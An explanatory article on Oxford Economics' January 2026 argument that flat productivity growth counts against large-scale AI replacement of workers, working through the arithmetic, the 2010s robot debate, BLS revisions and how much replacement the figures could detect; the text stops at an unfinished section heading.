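# Missing productivity gains as evidence against AI job replacement: the Oxford Economics argument of January 2026

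## What did Oxford Economics argue in January 2026?

In January 2026 the forecasting firm Oxford Economics argued that artificial intelligence (AI) was not yet replacing workers on a large scale. Part of its evidence was that productivity growth had not sped up. When software takes over people's work, a company needs fewer hours of labour for the same output. If that were happening across a whole economy, national statistics should show output per hour growing faster than before. In 2025 American employers had blamed some of their layoffs on AI, and recent graduates were having more trouble finding work. Productivity figures offered a way to check whether AI was behind either trend without relying on the reasons companies gave for cutting staff.

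Oxford Economics began in 1981 as a commercial venture with Oxford University's business college. By its own count, it now has over 450 economists and analysts in more than 20 offices. Central banks, regulators and large investors rely on its work, according to its web page *The economics of AI*. *The economics of AI* also lists AI research programmes run with companies such as Adobe, SAP and PwC. The January briefing came from the team behind the firm's main subscription service for macroeconomic forecasts. Reporters quoted Ben May, the firm's director of global macroeconomic research, on the briefing's findings. May spent seven years at the Bank of England and more than six at the consultancy Capital Economics before joining in 2014, according to the speaker biographies for *AI and the economy*, an Oxford Economics webinar held in February 2026.

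### Productivity, growth and acceleration

Labour productivity is inflation-adjusted output divided by hours worked. The Resolution Foundation's *Macro Outlook Q3 2026* (2026) describes it more plainly as the amount the average worker produces in an hour. Productivity growth is the percentage change in productivity over a given period, and acceleration is a rise in that growth rate.

Suppose an insurance office settles 1,000 claims in a year with 500 hours of staff time, so its labour productivity is 2 claims an hour. If productivity rises to 2.02 the next year and 2.04 the year after, it has grown by about 1% each year. Its level is the highest yet, but its growth has not accelerated. If the third figure had been 2.08, growth would have accelerated from 1% to about 3%. The office could achieve this by settling more claims in the same hours, or the same number of claims in fewer hours. Productivity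 rises in most years with or without AI, so we can learn little about replacement from a rise in its level.

The headline figure for US productivity growth is an annualised quarterly rate, which is the change over one quarter expressed as if it continued for a year. Annualising turns a 1% gain in three months into about 4.1%, and it also magnifies any noise in the quarter. The four-quarter rate, the change from the same quarter a year earlier, is steadier.

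### The four arguments of the briefing

Oxford Economics published *Evidence of an AI-driven shakeup of job markets is patchy* on 7 January 2026. The firm put a short summary on its website and the full text behind a download form, so most readers know the details from press accounts. The fullest is MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why AI's Jobs Disruption Is More Nuanced Than Feared*. Productivity is one of the briefing's four arguments, and the others concern layoffs, graduates and differences between countries.

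Oxford Economics acknowledged that more employers were naming AI as a reason for job cuts, but said they blamed AI for only about 4.5% of the US cuts announced in the first eleven months of 2025. The firm suspected that even this share was too high. In a passage reprinted in ITPro's *Businesses aren't laying off staff because of AI*, it said that blaming AI "conveys a more positive message to investors" than admitting to weak demand or past over-hiring.

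The firm also responded to research from the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, which found that unemployment had risen more in sectors that use AI more and where AI saves more time on tasks. It argued that companies in those sectors have the most to gain from trying the technology, and may cut other budgets, including wages, to pay for the trials. People would then lose their jobs because of AI spending, without any software doing their work. This is possible, but we would see the same correlation if AI were doing the work.

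Unemployment among recent US graduates rose after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Oxford Economics gave several reasons to doubt that AI was the cause, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. Graduate unemployment peaked in March 2025 and then fell, even though AI use was supposedly still spreading. The relationship between new graduates' unemployment and that of other graduates seemed to have shifted before generative AI arrived. In earlier US downturns, graduate unemployment had typically risen more sharply than overall unemployment. There were also more graduates, with the share of 25-to-29-year-olds in the eurozone who had a university education rising from 39% in 2019 to 45% in 2024.

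The firm compared the change in each country's graduate unemployment from the third quarter of 2022 to the third quarter of 2025 with the change in its overall unemployment. Graduate unemployment rose most where the whole labour market had weakened most, as in Canada and the United States, and changed much less in Japan and South Korea. An ordinary slowdown would produce this pattern.

The comparison between countries is weaker evidence against AI than it looks, because AI adoption also differs between them. *Modelling AI's macroeconomic impact* (Santaniello and Moroz, 2026), by two of the firm's economists, describes the United States as leading in adoption and Japan as lagging. At least for that pair, weak hiring and heavy AI use go together, so the comparison cannot rule out AI as a cause.

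Oxford Economics devotes two sentences of its public summary to productivity. It argues that if AI "were already replacing labour at scale, productivity growth should be accelerating". It finds that growth generally isn't accelerating, but warns that this "could change quickly if AI continues to develop rapidly" and is adopted quickly "by a wide range of firms".

This inference, called the productivity test here, has two premises, that large-scale replacement would raise productivity and that the expected gains had not appeared. For the second premise, the firm relied on a chart of the United States, Japan, the eurozone and the United Kingdom, where it found productivity "weak and volatile" since the release of generative AI.

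The word "generally" allows for exceptions, and the obvious one was the United States, where productivity had grown quickly after the pandemic. The firm attributed that growth to labour hoarding. Employers often keep more staff than they need during a downturn because rehiring is expensive, and this lowers measured productivity. When demand returns, the same staff produce more, so output per hour rises sharply even without new technology. The firm thought the later US slowdown was cyclical too.

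### Why AI use had not yet raised productivity

By January 2026, millions of people were already using AI at work and many of them were saving time, so Oxford Economics had to explain why so much use had produced so little productivity growth. Its general answer was that companies' use of AI was still "more experimental in nature", as quoted by ITPro. US survey evidence supported this, suggesting that adoption had levelled off or even declined at large companies, where the firm would have expected displacement first.

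It also argued that time saved on a task does not automatically become a gain for the company. Most products pass through several stages, and the slowest one sets the pace. Suppose junior staff at a law office draft ten contracts a week and a partner can review ten. If AI halves the drafting time, the office still finishes ten contracts a week, because the partner can't review more than that. To gain anything, the office has to change how contracts get reviewed, give the junior staff other useful work, or employ fewer of them. According to Oxford Economics, that kind of reorganisation has historically taken years.

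The example also shows why the firm could link flat productivity with little replacement. If the office dismissed half its drafters and still finished ten contracts a week, its output per hour would rise at once. If it keeps everyone and finishes the same number of contracts, its output per hour stays flat.

Some time savings may cancel out. In the briefing's hiring example, AI lets jobseekers apply for more posts and employers screen applications faster, but this may just produce a larger number of badly matched applications. The briefing also cited the payments company Klarna, whose chief executive planned to reverse part of 700 job cuts linked to AI after customer service quality suffered.

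### What "patchy" claims

Oxford Economics therefore doubted that AI would greatly raise unemployment rates "over the next few years". It saw too little evidence to substantially raise its near-term forecasts for productivity or unemployment because of AI alone, and it expected labour market shifts to be "evolutionary rather than revolutionary".

"Patchy" is a claim about scale. The firm accepted that there was anecdotal evidence of job losses in sectors open to automation, and that some industries might see real disruption, but it denied that these losses had a large effect on the whole economy. A few thousand copywriters or call-centre workers losing their jobs to AI in 2025 would not contradict the briefing, because well over a million Americans lose a job in a typical month for various reasons.

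Oxford Economics did not rule out that AI could later replace workers on a large scale, but it left that outcome out of its central forecast. Workplace Insight's *Evidence of AI-driven job losses remains limited, says Oxford Economics report* describes the firm as treating it as "a risk rather than an inevitability".

Some of the coverage was much less careful. The phrase "corporate fiction" comes from the headline of a Fortune article, *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026). It appears neither in Oxford Economics' summary nor in the passages reporters quoted from the full text. Other outlets then attributed the phrase to Oxford Economics, including IBTimes UK in *AI Layoffs Branded a 'Corporate Fiction' by Oxford Economics*, which also got the briefing's name wrong. Oxford Economics wrote that it suspected "some firms" of trying to "dress up layoffs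 as a good news story", which concerns the motives of some employers and leaves open how many of the layoffs AI caused.

Lichtenberg also strengthened the productivity claim, writing that output per remaining worker would "skyrocket" if machines were replacing people at scale. The firm had written only that productivity growth should be accelerating, so a modest acceleration would meet its condition but not Lichtenberg's.

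### Did the firm change its mind?

Seven months before the January briefing, Oxford Economics' *Educated but unemployed, a rising reality for US college grads* (2025) attributed the rise in graduate unemployment mainly to a structural shift in technology hiring while the supply of workers was growing strongly. It also saw "signs that entry-level positions are being displaced" by AI. Matthew Martin, the senior economist who wrote the report, called this "some of the first evidence that we're seeing" in Axios' *AI is keeping recent college grads out of work* (2025). By January the firm was calling the same rise "cyclical rather than structural", as quoted by Lichtenberg. Graduate unemployment had fallen from its peak in between, which may partly explain why the firm's view changed.

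In February, within five weeks, a forecast by Michael Pearce, the firm's chief US economist, complicated the argument about productivity. *Top analyst warns the economy is figuring out how to grow without …* (Ma, 2026) reported that he expected US output to grow by 2.8% in 2026 with an almost flat workforce. That growth would have to come largely from productivity, which Pearce said was advancing. He credited a strong economy, a more dynamic business environment and earlier spending on research and development, and expected AI to matter more later in the decade. He also thought AI adoption was poised to weigh on payrolls, and that rising productivity might hold back job growth in the near term "as firms can do more with fewer workers".

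Pearce's forecast is compatible with the January conclusion but relies on a different argument. In January, the firm could argue that productivity growth had generally not accelerated. If US productivity is picking up, the firm has to show that something other than AI is responsible, which is harder to do with aggregate figures.

Oxford Economics kept its overall judgement in later statements and added detail on jobs. The first issue of its regular *US AI Tracker* (2026), published on 23 February, found unemployment rising faster in occupations exposed to AI, especially among younger workers. It attributed most of this to a growing supply of workers and only a small part to AI-driven layoffs.

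In March, Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (2026) called mass job destruction "improbable", because it would require AI to produce huge productivity gains and mainly replace workers instead of making them more productive. This applies the January argument's link between replacement and productivity to the future. The firm also conceded that AI might prove better at automating jobs than earlier technologies.

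The May issue, Oxford Economics' *US AI tracker* (2026), moves further from January's picture of companies experimenting with AI. It describes AI as mainstream in leading sectors, though more than two-thirds of the companies using it did so for only a few business functions. The firm thought this limited use explained why the effects on overall productivity and employment were still mostly small. In the information sector, which adopted AI earliest, hiring and layoffs had both risen while total employment had barely changed. The firm took this as a sign of wider restructuring to come.

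In August, a Financial Times article carried by The Irish Times still cited Oxford Economics' "patchy" finding from January and the lack of faster productivity growth as reasons for caution. Over the summer, AI had been the reason employers most often gave for job cuts.

In September, Santaniello and Moroz set out the firm's assumption that generative AI would raise US productivity by about 3.5% within a decade and 4.5% in the long run. They called this fairly cautious, since other published estimates of the long-run gain ranged from about 1% to more than 12%. Spread evenly, 3.5% over ten years is about a third of a percentage point a year. They also expected adoption to speed up only towards the end of the 2020s, so the early gains would be smaller. Gains of this size would be very hard to detect in figures that the firm itself had called volatile. The January test could therefore count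 against large-scale replacement, but a small amount of replacement could have gone unseen in the data.

Oxford Economics' central forecast still had AI mostly helping workers, with no lasting rise in unemployment. The firm also modelled a scenario called AI Disruption, in which companies adopt AI quickly, productivity rises strongly and displaced workers struggle to find new jobs. In that scenario, world output grows by 2.8% a year in the 2030s, compared with 2.4% in the central forecast. This is less than the nearly 3% in a scenario with similar productivity gains and a healthier labour market, because households that have lost income spend less.

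## Why should replacing workers speed up productivity growth?

The argument starts from simple arithmetic. Output per hour rises whenever output grows faster than hours. For small changes, we can subtract one growth rate from the other:

productivity growth ≈ output growth − growth in hours

This relationship follows from the definition of productivity, so it holds whatever caused the change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes figures for output, hours and productivity every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output grew at an annualised rate of 3.7% and hours at 0.1%, so productivity grew at 3.6%.

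Subtracting hours growth from output growth gives a less accurate figure for productivity growth when the changes are large. Between 1998 and 2013, US business output grew by 42% and hours did not grow, so productivity also grew by 42%. In a 2014 explainer, BLS estimated by subtraction that if hours had grown by 10%, productivity would have grown by 32%. The exact method, dividing 1.42 by 1.10, gives 29%.

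Replacement raises productivity by cutting hours or, if the displaced people find other work, by adding output.

### How BLS measures output and hours

BLS takes its output figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), the agency that compiles US gross domestic product (GDP). The figures measure inflation-adjusted value added, which is what businesses produce minus the materials and services they buy from each other. The BEA removes general government, nonprofit institutions and households from GDP to get business output, which was about 77% of GDP in 2025. The headline productivity figure also excludes farms, which lowers the share to about 76%.

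Governments and charities don't sell most of their services, so the BEA often values their output at what they pay their staff. BLS's *How is output measured?* explains that output then grows exactly as fast as the labour going into it, which implies no productivity growth. If a tax office replaced half its clerks with software, this method would show its output falling along with its hours. BLS leaves these sectors out of its headline figure to avoid this distortion, so the figure doesn't capture any replacement inside them.

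To measure hours worked, BLS starts with a monthly employer survey of jobs and paid hours. The *Office of Productivity and Technology* section of its handbook of methods describes the adjustments. BLS subtracts paid leave, adds the unpaid extra hours of salaried staff, and uses a household survey to add the self-employed and unpaid family workers. A copywriter who loses a staff job to AI and goes freelance therefore stays in the figures. A surgeon's hour counts the same as a cleaner's. Only human time counts, so an AI system adds nothing to hours, but anything it helps a business sell can add to output.

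### An economy of 1,000 workers

In a hypothetical economy, 1,000 workers each produce 100 units a year, or 100,000 in total. They all work the same hours, so output per worker and output per hour grow at the same rate. If AI takes over the work of 50 people, their employers dismiss them, and total output stays the same, output per worker rises to 100,000 divided by 950, or 105.3 units, a gain of 5.3%.

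Now suppose the 50 people find other jobs, where they produce 60 units each. The remaining 950 workers and the AI still produce 100,000 units, and the new jobs add 3,000. Output per worker is 103,000 divided by 1,000, or 103, a gain of 3%.

The economy is better off in the second case, because it produces 3,000 more units and nobody is out of work. Its productivity gain is smaller only because the new jobs produce less than the average job. Productivity figures are therefore a poor guide to how displaced workers are faring. But replacement raises productivity in both cases, and would do so even if the new jobs produced only 10 units each.

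The same arithmetic applies when employers use AI instead of hiring. Suppose demand rises to 105,000 units, which would normally require 50 more workers. If AI does the extra work, the original 1,000 workers produce 105,000 units and productivity rises by 5%, although nobody has lost a job. The test can therefore cover a hiring freeze for graduates as well as layoffs.

### Why faster growth needs continuing replacement

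In the first case, where the 50 people stay out of work, output per worker rises from 100 to 105.3. If AI takes over no more work the following year, output per worker stays at 105.3 and growth is zero. Productivity therefore grows faster only while AI is replacing workers. This table compares a single round of replacement with one in which AI takes over the work of another 50 people every year, with total output fixed at 100,000.

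| Year | Workers, single round | Productivity growth | Workers, 50 replaced every year | Productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | – | 1,000 | – |
| 1 | 950 | 5.3% | 950 | 5.3% |
| 2 | 950 | 0% | 900 | 5.6% |
| 3 | 950 | 0% | 850 | 5.9% |

Productivity also grows for other reasons. If it would have grown by 1.5% a year anyway, a single round of replacement would raise growth to about 6.8% for one year, and then growth would return to 1.5%. The growth rate two years later would look normal, even though 50 people had lost their jobs to AI. The test can detect replacement while it is happening or soon afterwards, but it can easily miss a round that ended earlier.

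Machines have been replacing some workers for a long time, and the usual rate of productivity growth already includes the effect. Replacement raises growth above that rate only if it happens faster than before. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, said in a 2015 speech that if technology is replacing more people than it used to, "you would expect productivity to be rising more rapidly" (quoted in Angry Bear's *Thoughts on Summers on the Productivity Slowdown*, 2015).

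The spread of computers shows how a boost to growth can fade even when companies keep using the technology. US productivity grew by about 1.5% a year from 1974 to 1994, then by about 3% a year for a decade, and then by only about 1.2% a year, according to the economist Chad Syverson in Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?*.

### The logic of the test

Written out step by step, the productivity test runs as follows:

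1. If AI is replacing workers on a large scale, productivity growth is accelerating.
2. Productivity growth is not accelerating.
3. Therefore, AI is not replacing workers on a large scale.

Logicians call this form of argument modus tollens: if P then Q; not Q; so not P. It is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises. We can check the second premise against published figures. The first goes beyond the identity, because it needs four assumptions about what happens when AI replaces people:

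- AI actually does the work. If employers dismiss 50 people and blame AI, but no software takes over, output falls to 95,000. Dividing by 950 gives 100, so productivity hasn't changed.
- Output doesn't fall, or at least falls by less than hours. If it slipped to 98,000, productivity would still rise by 3.2%. At 95,000 the gain would be gone.
- The statistics capture both output and hours. If the AI's share of the work went unrecorded, measured output would be 95,000 and measured productivity would stay at 100.
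- Nothing else pulls productivity down at the same time. An energy shortage that cut total output by 5% would cancel the gain, even though AI was still doing the work of 50 people.

The first assumption makes the test useful for checking companies' claims. When a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway, AI adds nothing to output per hour. But productivity would also be flat if AI were replacing people and one of the other assumptions failed.

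The last assumption is the hardest to check. BLS describes productivity as reflecting "the joint effects of many influences", including investment, how fully companies use their capacity, management and workers' effort. Nobody can observe what productivity growth would have been without AI, so people who use the test compare actual growth with past growth instead. If growth would otherwise have slowed, AI could be adding to productivity without any visible acceleration.

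The first premise is therefore a claim about what is likely, which fits Oxford Economics' cautious wording. Flat productivity growth makes large-scale replacement less probable, by an amount that depends on how well the assumptions hold and how much replacement counts as "large-scale".

### Why rising productivity doesn't prove replacement

Productivity can rise for many reasons other than replacement, so a rise doesn't by itself show that AI is replacing workers. If all 1,000 workers kept their jobs and better tools let each of them produce 105.3 units, productivity would rise by the same 5.3%.

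Productivity can also surge in a recession. From the fourth quarter of 2008 to the fourth quarter of 2009, US business productivity grew by 5.6%, which BLS called the highest four-quarter rate in more than 35 years. Output fell slightly, but hours fell by about 6% as employers cut jobs. Unemployment was close to 10%. Someone who looked only at productivity and unemployment could have wrongly concluded that automation was replacing workers.

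In the late 1990s, productivity growth sped up while unemployment was low and wages were rising. The Economic Policy Institute (EPI) in Washington uses that period to argue that faster technological progress need not harm workers.

If productivity growth accelerates, the second premise is false and the test no longer gives a reason to doubt large-scale replacement. But faster growth alone wouldn't show that replacement is happening. We would also need to know what caused the acceleration.

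### The robot debate of the 2010s

Economists used the same argument in the 2010s, when many people feared that robots and software would soon cause mass unemployment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation's *Worry about slow productivity growth not fast productivity growth* (2014) argued that if automation let the remaining workers produce more, "it would show up as rising productivity", but productivity growth had been slow.

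The Center for Economic and Policy Research (CEPR), another Washington think tank, argued in *If the Machines Are Taking our Jobs, They Are Hiding It* (2015) that if machines weren't causing weak demand for workers, then bad economic policy was. It conceded that weak economic growth was probably part of the reason for slow productivity growth.

Two years later, CEPR (2017) applied the test to manufacturing, where companies use the most robots. US companies had installed an average of 22,000 robots a year over the previous three years, compared with a peak of about 16,000 before the 2007–09 recession. Yet manufacturing productivity had grown by less than 0.2% a year over the previous four years. This is a sharper test than using the whole economy, because changes in other industries can't hide the effect of the robots.

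Lawrence Mishel of EPI had added investment to the argument. Companies replacing people with machines would have to buy the machines, so in *The Missing Footprint of the Robots* Mishel looked for a surge in spending on equipment and software as well as in productivity. He found that growth in both had slowed.

He and his colleague Josh Bivens developed the argument in May 2017, in EPI's *The zombie robot argument lurches on*. They were responding to press coverage of a study by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who had estimated that robots cost the United States between 360,000 and 670,000 jobs from 1990 to 2007. Mishel and Bivens compared average annual growth rates across several periods:

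| Period | Labour productivity | Capital investment | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1973–1995 | 1.5% | 3.8% | 16.4% |
| 1995–2002 | 3.3% | 5.1% | 16.3% |
| 2002–2007 | 2.2% | 2.9% | 6.5% |
| 2007–2016 | 1.3% | 1.7% | 4.2% |

They inferred that automation had slowed over the previous 10 to 15 years and so could not explain weak wages and hiring. They attributed these to policies on trade, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment.

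They also checked how quickly employment was shifting between occupations, using data from ITIF's *False Alarmism* (2017). In the 1940s, occupations that were growing as a share of total employment gained 13.4% of all jobs from those that were shrinking. From 2000 to 2010, the figure was 6.3%. Errors in GDP can't explain this drop, because the measure doesn't depend on output.

Together, these figures are good evidence against a surge in automation. They are weaker evidence that automation had slowed, because the 2007–09 recession also held back investment. Hours worked then recovered along with the economy, and BLS identified this rise in hours as an important reason for slow productivity growth between 2009 and 2013.

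The productivity figures also could not refute Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, because even its upper end works out to about 40,000 jobs a year. That is a few hundredths of one percent of American employment, far too little to notice in national productivity. Mishel and Bivens challenged the estimate on other grounds, mainly the assumptions Acemoglu and Restrepo used to turn local effects into a national total.

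Summers accepted that replacing workers should raise productivity, but he was reluctant to conclude that machines were replacing few of them. He could see machines doing the work of airport staff and shop cashiers, and many low-skilled people had stopped working. He therefore gave more weight to the possibility that the statistics were missing some of the growth, according to Bruegel's *The puzzle of technical dis-employment and productivity slowdown* (2015). Adam Posen, another economist, also trusted the job figures more than GDP, because statisticians count workers directly but have to construct much of GDP.

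Mismeasurement was a poor explanation for the slowdown. John Fernald, an economist who specialises in productivity data, replied that known errors amounted to one or two tenths of a percentage point, while productivity growth had slowed by about two points. Syverson estimated that US output in 2017 would have been at least $3 trillion higher without the slowdown, but the largest published estimate of what consumers gained from new digital products was about $850 billion. He also found that productivity had slowed in 29 of 30 advanced economies, and that the slowdown was no worse in countries where information technology mattered more.

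American unemployment fell from 10% in late 2009 to below 5% in 2017, which also counted against the idea that robots were causing mass joblessness.

EPI later applied the argument to AI, in the report that discusses the late 1990s. Using data up to 2023, it argued that productivity growth had been historically slow over the latest business cycles, and that technology was therefore destroying jobs more slowly than before. Oxford Economics used the same reasoning in 2026, but its evidence was less clear-cut because it had to account for a recent period of fast US growth, whereas Mishel and Bivens could point to growth that had fallen by more than half since the late 1990s.

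## How much replacement would the figures reveal?

Oxford Economics' public summary refers to AI replacing labour "at scale" but doesn't give a number. We can work one out by applying the arithmetic of the 1,000-worker economy to the United States.

American employers had 158.7 million jobs on their payrolls in April 2026, according to *All Employees, Total Nonfarm (PAYEMS)* in FRED, the St Louis Fed's economic database. If AI takes over 1% of those jobs in a year and total output stays the same, output per hour rises by about 1%. An extra percentage point of productivity growth therefore corresponds to about 1.6 million jobs replaced in that year. Employers laid off 1.6 million people for all reasons in September 2026 alone, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*.

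This illustrative calculation assumes that AI does all the work of the people it replaces, that they worked average hours and that they don't find other jobs. The last assumption is the least realistic. If they moved to jobs that produced 60% as much as the average job, as in the 1,000-worker example, AI would have to replace roughly 2.7 million jobs to add a percentage point to productivity growth. The headline productivity figure also leaves out government and nonprofit employees, which slightly lowers the number of replaced jobs needed.

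### Estimates of AI job losses so far

Employers blamed AI for about 55,000 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2025, which Oxford Economics put at 4.5% of all job cuts. Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). These counts leave out hiring freezes and jobs that employers don't refill. Goldman also modeled AI's net effect on employment and estimated a loss of about 11,000 jobs a month as of June 2026.

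The table converts these figures into productivity gains, again assuming that output stays the same and nobody finds another job. The last row shows the gain if every month of a year matched May 2026, the record month for AI-attributed cuts, when employers announced 38,579.

| Estimate | Jobs | Gain in output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts blamed on AI, January–November 2025 | 55,000 | 0.03% |
| Cuts blamed on AI, May 2023–October 2026 | 208,000 | 0.13% in total, or 0.04% a year |
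| Goldman's net loss of 11,000 jobs a month | 132,000 a year | 0.08% a year |
| Record month repeated for a year | 463,000 | 0.29% |

BLS publishes productivity growth to one decimal place, so the estimates in the first three rows would change a year's published figure by at most 0.1 points. Flat productivity growth is compatible with all of them.

### Amodei's unemployment forecast

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, made a much stronger claim in May 2025. He said that in as little as one year and at most five, AI could do away with half of the white-collar jobs open to beginners and leave between 10% and 20% of the labour force unemployed, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025).

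US unemployment was 4.4% in December 2025, according to BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026). If AI raised it to 10% while the labour force, average hours and total output stayed the same, about 9.6 million more people would be out of work, and the employed share of the labour force would fall from 95.6% to 90%. Output per hour would then be 6.2% higher, because 95.6 divided by 90 is 1.062. The table shows this gain spread over five years and over two, and the equivalent figures for 20% unemployment.

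| Unemployment reaches | Total gain in output per hour | Extra growth per year over five years | Extra growth per year over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.2% | 1.2 points | 3.1 points |
| 20% | 19.5% | 3.6 points | 9.3 points |

These figures may understate what Amodei had in mind, because they hold output fixed. In one future he described, the economy grows by 10% a year, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO predicts 20% unemployment from AI*. If output grew that fast while unemployment rose to 20% over five years, productivity would grow by about 14% a year.

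But the table also assumes a steady pace of replacement. If the number of people AI replaced doubled each year, and unemployment reached 10% in the fifth year, the extra productivity growth would be about 0.2 points in the first year, then 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 and 3.2. On this path, there would have been almost no extra growth to see when Oxford Economics published its briefing, seven months after Amodei's interview.

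The unemployment rate is a more direct check on the forecast, and so far it has moved the other way. It fell to 4.0% in November 2026, according to *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026). The fall offers only limited reassurance, because the labour force had shrunk by 1 million over the year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. They no longer add to hours worked, though, so the productivity test can detect replacement that the unemployment rate misses.

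Amodei repeated the warning in January 2026. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). The forecast's five years run until May 2030, so it could still come true.

### How much BLS revises its figures

Any extra growth from AI has to be detected in figures that BLS keeps revising, often by more than the extra growth itself. The table shows how BLS revised several of these figures in releases from January to November 2026.

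| Period and measure | Earlier figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025, annualised | 3.3% | 4.1%, then 4.2% |
| First quarter of 2026, annualised | 0.8% | 0.3%, then 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026, annualised | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| 2024, annual average | 2.8% | 3.0%, then 3.2% |
| Second quarter of 2025, four-quarter rate | 1.5% | 2.4% |

The last row matters most for the January argument. When Oxford Economics published its briefing, the latest available four-quarter rate of productivity growth was 1.5%, because a government shutdown had delayed the next release until the following day. By November, BLS put growth over the same four quarters at 2.4%, which is 0.9 percentage points higher. Replacing about 1.4 million workers with AI in a year would raise productivity growth by the same amount.

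Some revisions come from changes to the output estimates. The BEA bases its first estimates of output partly on projections, and replaces them as survey and tax data arrive. It also updates the national accounts every September, going back five years, according to BLS's handbook of methods. The September 2026 update explains the revision for the second quarter of 2026, in which BLS raised output growth by 0.7 points and left hours unchanged. A lower estimate of output also caused the initial drop from 0.8% to 0.3% for the first quarter, as BLS explained in June.

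The BEA also changes what it counts as output about every five years. In 2013 it began to treat research and development and original artistic works as investment. That update raised GDP for 2011 by 3.1% but added only 0.17 percentage points to average annual growth from 1995 to 2011, according to *How large are long-term revisions to estimates of U.S. labor productivity growth?* (Glaser, Meyer and colleagues, 2024).

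The other main source of revisions is the count of jobs. Once a year, in a correction called a benchmark, BLS checks its monthly employer survey against a nearly complete count, taken mainly from state unemployment insurance tax records, and revises the survey figures. BLS reported that the February 2026 benchmark lowered the number of jobs in March 2025 by 898,000 and cut job growth during 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The reduction was more than four times as large as Goldman's count of all AI-attributed layoffs since May 2023.

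A benchmark revision that lowers the job count also lowers hours worked, which raises measured productivity. BLS first put productivity growth over the four quarters to the third quarter of 2025 at 1.9%, with output up 2.8% and hours up 0.9%. It now puts it at 2.7%, with output up 3.0% and hours up 0.4%. Most of the revision came from the lower figure for hours, which is probably due mainly to the benchmark.

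That benchmark was unusually large, at 0.5% of all jobs compared with an average of 0.2% over the previous ten years. The next one looks much smaller. BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimates that it will lower the March 2026 count by 79,000.

BLS also reports, in *Sources and footnotes for tables*, that the third estimate of a quarter's annualised growth differs from the first by between −1.1 and +1.4 points about 80% of the time. Revisions continue for years. Glaser and colleagues, who work at BLS, followed each quarter from 2000 to 2015 for five years and found that the average revision, up or down, was 1.64 points. First-quarter estimates were the least reliable.

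The four-quarter rate is steadier, but it can still move by almost a percentage point when BLS corrects its job count, as it did for 2025.

### Separating replacement from normal variation

Productivity growth would vary a lot even if BLS measured it perfectly. The annual average was −1.5% in 2022, 2.0% in 2023, 3.2% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. Glaser and colleagues report that annualised quarterly growth from 2000 to 2015, after five years of revisions, had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, so a typical quarter was about that far from the average.

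Averaging over longer periods smooths out some of this variation. If each quarter varies independently of the others, the standard deviation of a one-year average is half as large, about 1.5 points. For a five-year average it is about 0.6. Statisticians often treat a change as clearly unusual if it exceeds two standard deviations. By that standard, replacement would have to reach the following levels to stand out:

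| Length of the period | Extra growth needed per year | Jobs replaced per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 2.9 points | 4.5 million |
| Two years | 2.1 points | 3.2 million |
| Five years | 1.3 points | 2.0 million |

These thresholds are rough. The years from 2000 to 2015 include a severe recession, which makes the normal variation look larger than it would be in calmer times. But the calculation also treats the usual growth rate as known, even though that rate drifts. For instance, the computer boom lifted growth for a decade, and a similar boom today could look like replacement by AI.

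Rapid mass replacement would be hard to miss in the productivity figures. If AI pushed unemployment to 10% within two years, annual productivity growth would be 3.1 percentage points higher, well above the two-year threshold of 2.1. A rise to 20% would stand out whether it took two years or five. The test can therefore provide strong evidence against claims that changes this large are already happening.

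Slower versions of the forecast are harder to reject. A steady rise to 10% unemployment over five years adds 1.2 points a year, just below the five-year threshold. In October 2026, Goldman's Joseph Briggs estimated that up to 9% of workers could be displaced during the transition to AI, according to Lichtenberg. If that displacement took ten years and none of those workers found other jobs, it would add just under a point a year, and we would need about a decade of data to detect it confidently. Many of them would find other jobs, so the real effect would probably be smaller.

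Replacement at the currently estimated rate is far too small for the test to detect. Even if the true number were ten times Goldman's figure of 11,000 jobs a month, AI would be replacing about 1.3 million workers a year and adding about 0.8 percentage points to productivity growth, which is below even the five-year threshold. So we can't determine from flat productivity growth whether AI is replacing a hundred thousand people a year or a million.

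Much of the public argument is about numbers in that range. If AI kept 200,000 graduates a year from finding work, the effect on them would be serious, but productivity growth would rise by only about 0.13 percentage points.

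## Was productivity growth really failing to accelerate?

Oxford Economics supported its claim that productivity growth wasn't accelerating with a chart of the United States, Japan, the eurozone and the United Kingdom, where it found productivity "weak and volatile", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

The test depends on whether productivity growth is accelerating, not on how high it is. A rise from 0.2% to 0.8% a year would count as acceleration even though growth was still weak, and strong but steady growth of 3% would not.

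"Weak" was a poor description of US productivity growth, even on the figures available on 7 January 2026. Productivity had grown by 2.8% in 2024 and by 1.8% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle. According to a column in BOE Report (2026), Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, had signalled in December that productivity growth could help bring down inflation. But the firm was right that US productivity growth had slowed, to 1.5% over the year to the second quarter of 2025.

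### The release of 8 January 2026

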